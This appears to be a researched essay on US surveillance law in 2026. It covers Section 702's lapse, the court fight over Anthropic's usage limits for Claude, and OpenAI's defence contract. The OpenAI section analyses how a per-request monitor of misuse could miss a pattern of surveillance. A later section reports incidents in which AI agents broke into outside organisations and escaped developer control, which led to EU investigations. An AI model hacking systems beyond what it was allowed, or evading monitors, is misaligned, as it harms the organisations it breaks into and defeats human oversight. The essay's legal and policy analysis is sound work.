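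Section 702 expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House had passed a renewal until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate voted 52–47 against taking it up. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House then failed to pass even a short extension.

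The expiry has changed little so far. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence testified that the amount collected had not fallen substantially. Some members of Congress want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose this because it would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that reform is more urgent now that AI makes it cheap to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

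### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to remove a barrier to surveillance in an AI company's contract. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed many uses, including offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

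The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable to run weapons by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

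The department objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department has no interest in it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds, arguing that supplier control creates uncertainty in operations. Patel supports Anthropic's limits but wrote that he would probably have refused the deal as defence secretary, because no military can let a contractor switch off technology it depends on.

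On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump instead ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal decision followed on 3 March.

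Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
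| Effect | Label cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stays in force |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivery, and argued mainly that it did not trust the company. The judge also noted that, the day after the formal decision, a senior official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

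The Washington court read its statute much more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It also pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for the government, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

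Nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. Seventeen former security officials who supported Anthropic similarly warned that companies will avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for one it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

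On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

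The California ruling also shows that the surveillance limit could do little in practice. The limit existed only in the contract and protected only Americans. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, so it could not have detected a violation unless somebody told it. It also could not shut the model down. No published evidence shows that the department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or that the contract stopped it from doing so.

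### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defended the agreement in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and that labelling Anthropic a risk was terrible. According to Barak, the two sides agreed not to use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing data on Americans that the government has bought. No statute clearly forbids that analysis, so the contract goes further than the law on this point.

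Barak acknowledges that the contract doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners and doesn't apply to domestic agencies such as ICE and the FBI. The deal doesn't currently cover the department's own intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and OpenAI has promised to announce any change.

He thinks the wording matters less than the safeguards. OpenAI can build protections into the system and place its engineers alongside the users, and he argues that these safeguards don't have to be perfect because mass surveillance requires so many requests. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a monitor caught only one improper request in a thousand, an operation of 10,000 such requests would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of triggering at least one alert.

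That calculation assumes that each request has a separate chance of being caught. A request to describe the people in one picture looks the same whether the camera is used to guard a barracks or to watch a neighbourhood, so a monitor that misses the first request could miss all 10,000. The monitor would have to check the whole pattern of use. An engineer who noticed something wrong in classified work could not simply tell the public. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business. Neither company has published results that would show whether the protections work.

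### Whether political norms are the main barrier left

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that contracts or existing laws can prevent mass camera surveillance for long. He estimates that watching every American camera will soon be affordable, and thinks the only remaining barrier then will be the political expectation that the government doesn't do such things. He argues that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with companies, and that a government refused by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could wait a year or so and use a freely available model that is good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

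The legal argument is too broad. *Carpenter* had already limited the third-party doctrine when he wrote, and *Chatrie* has limited it further since. The Baltimore ruling suggests that some judges would treat constant camera tracking of a whole city the same way. Laws that let people sue have also changed what companies do. To settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on face and fingerprint data, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide.

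Patel's practical argument is harder to answer. A contract binds only the company that signs it, and a free model has no supplier who can object. He also points out that officials would never call their own programme mass surveillance. The NSA once justified collecting nearly every American's phone records by claiming that all of them were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, and a secret court agreed. A contract that allows all lawful uses would have allowed this collection while the court's interpretation stood.

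Norms and laws can complement each other. Public anger made Ring drop its plan to work with Flock and also led Congress to restrict the NSA. Patel himself wants laws against an AI-powered surveillance state. The most useful law would probably cover government purchases and the analysis of footage from many cameras, where current rules are weakest.

### When an agent breaks in and nobody ordered it

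Computer crime laws generally punish intentional acts. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have intended the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, and prosecutors can't charge a model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for hacking but excludes claims for negligent software design. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but would have to prove carelessness and a loss that the court recognises.

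European law offers a little more. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product and don't require a victim to prove fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not surveillance alone. The GDPR does allow compensation for distress, though the victim would first have to show who was responsible for the data. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

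Responsibility is even less clear when a customer runs the agent. If a landlord's AI agent opened a tenant's camera to answer a harmless question, the landlord and the developer could each blame the other, since the landlord chose the task and the developer trained the model.

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026, though it could delay the decision until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

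The European Commission would act under the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. These rules require developers to address the risks of hacking and of AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission would therefore have to show only that the company had failed to manage the risk, not that anyone intended a break-in. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

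The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached the real internet. But the developers hadn't meant them to, and lawmakers were probably thinking of deliberate trials. The Commission's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Any fine would go to public funds, and the organisations that the agents broke into would still have to seek compensation themselves.

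### Violations that surface late

A record of court cases and fines includes only what somebody discovered. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, because they could not prove that the government had collected their communications. At that point the public legal record showed almost no wrongdoing by the NSA. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much the agency was collecting. A secret court had been approving the bulk collection of phone records since 2006. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended the programme.

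Official oversight exposes some violations without a leak, but slowly. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data in an April 2022 opinion that the public could not read for another year. The people the FBI searched for included protesters and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The FBI now reports that more than 99 percent of its searches follow the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes a more recent ruling that the government has not released. According to press reports, the court objected that agencies had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Auditors checking the logs would not have found those searches, so they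 could have occurred even when the reported compliance rate was high.
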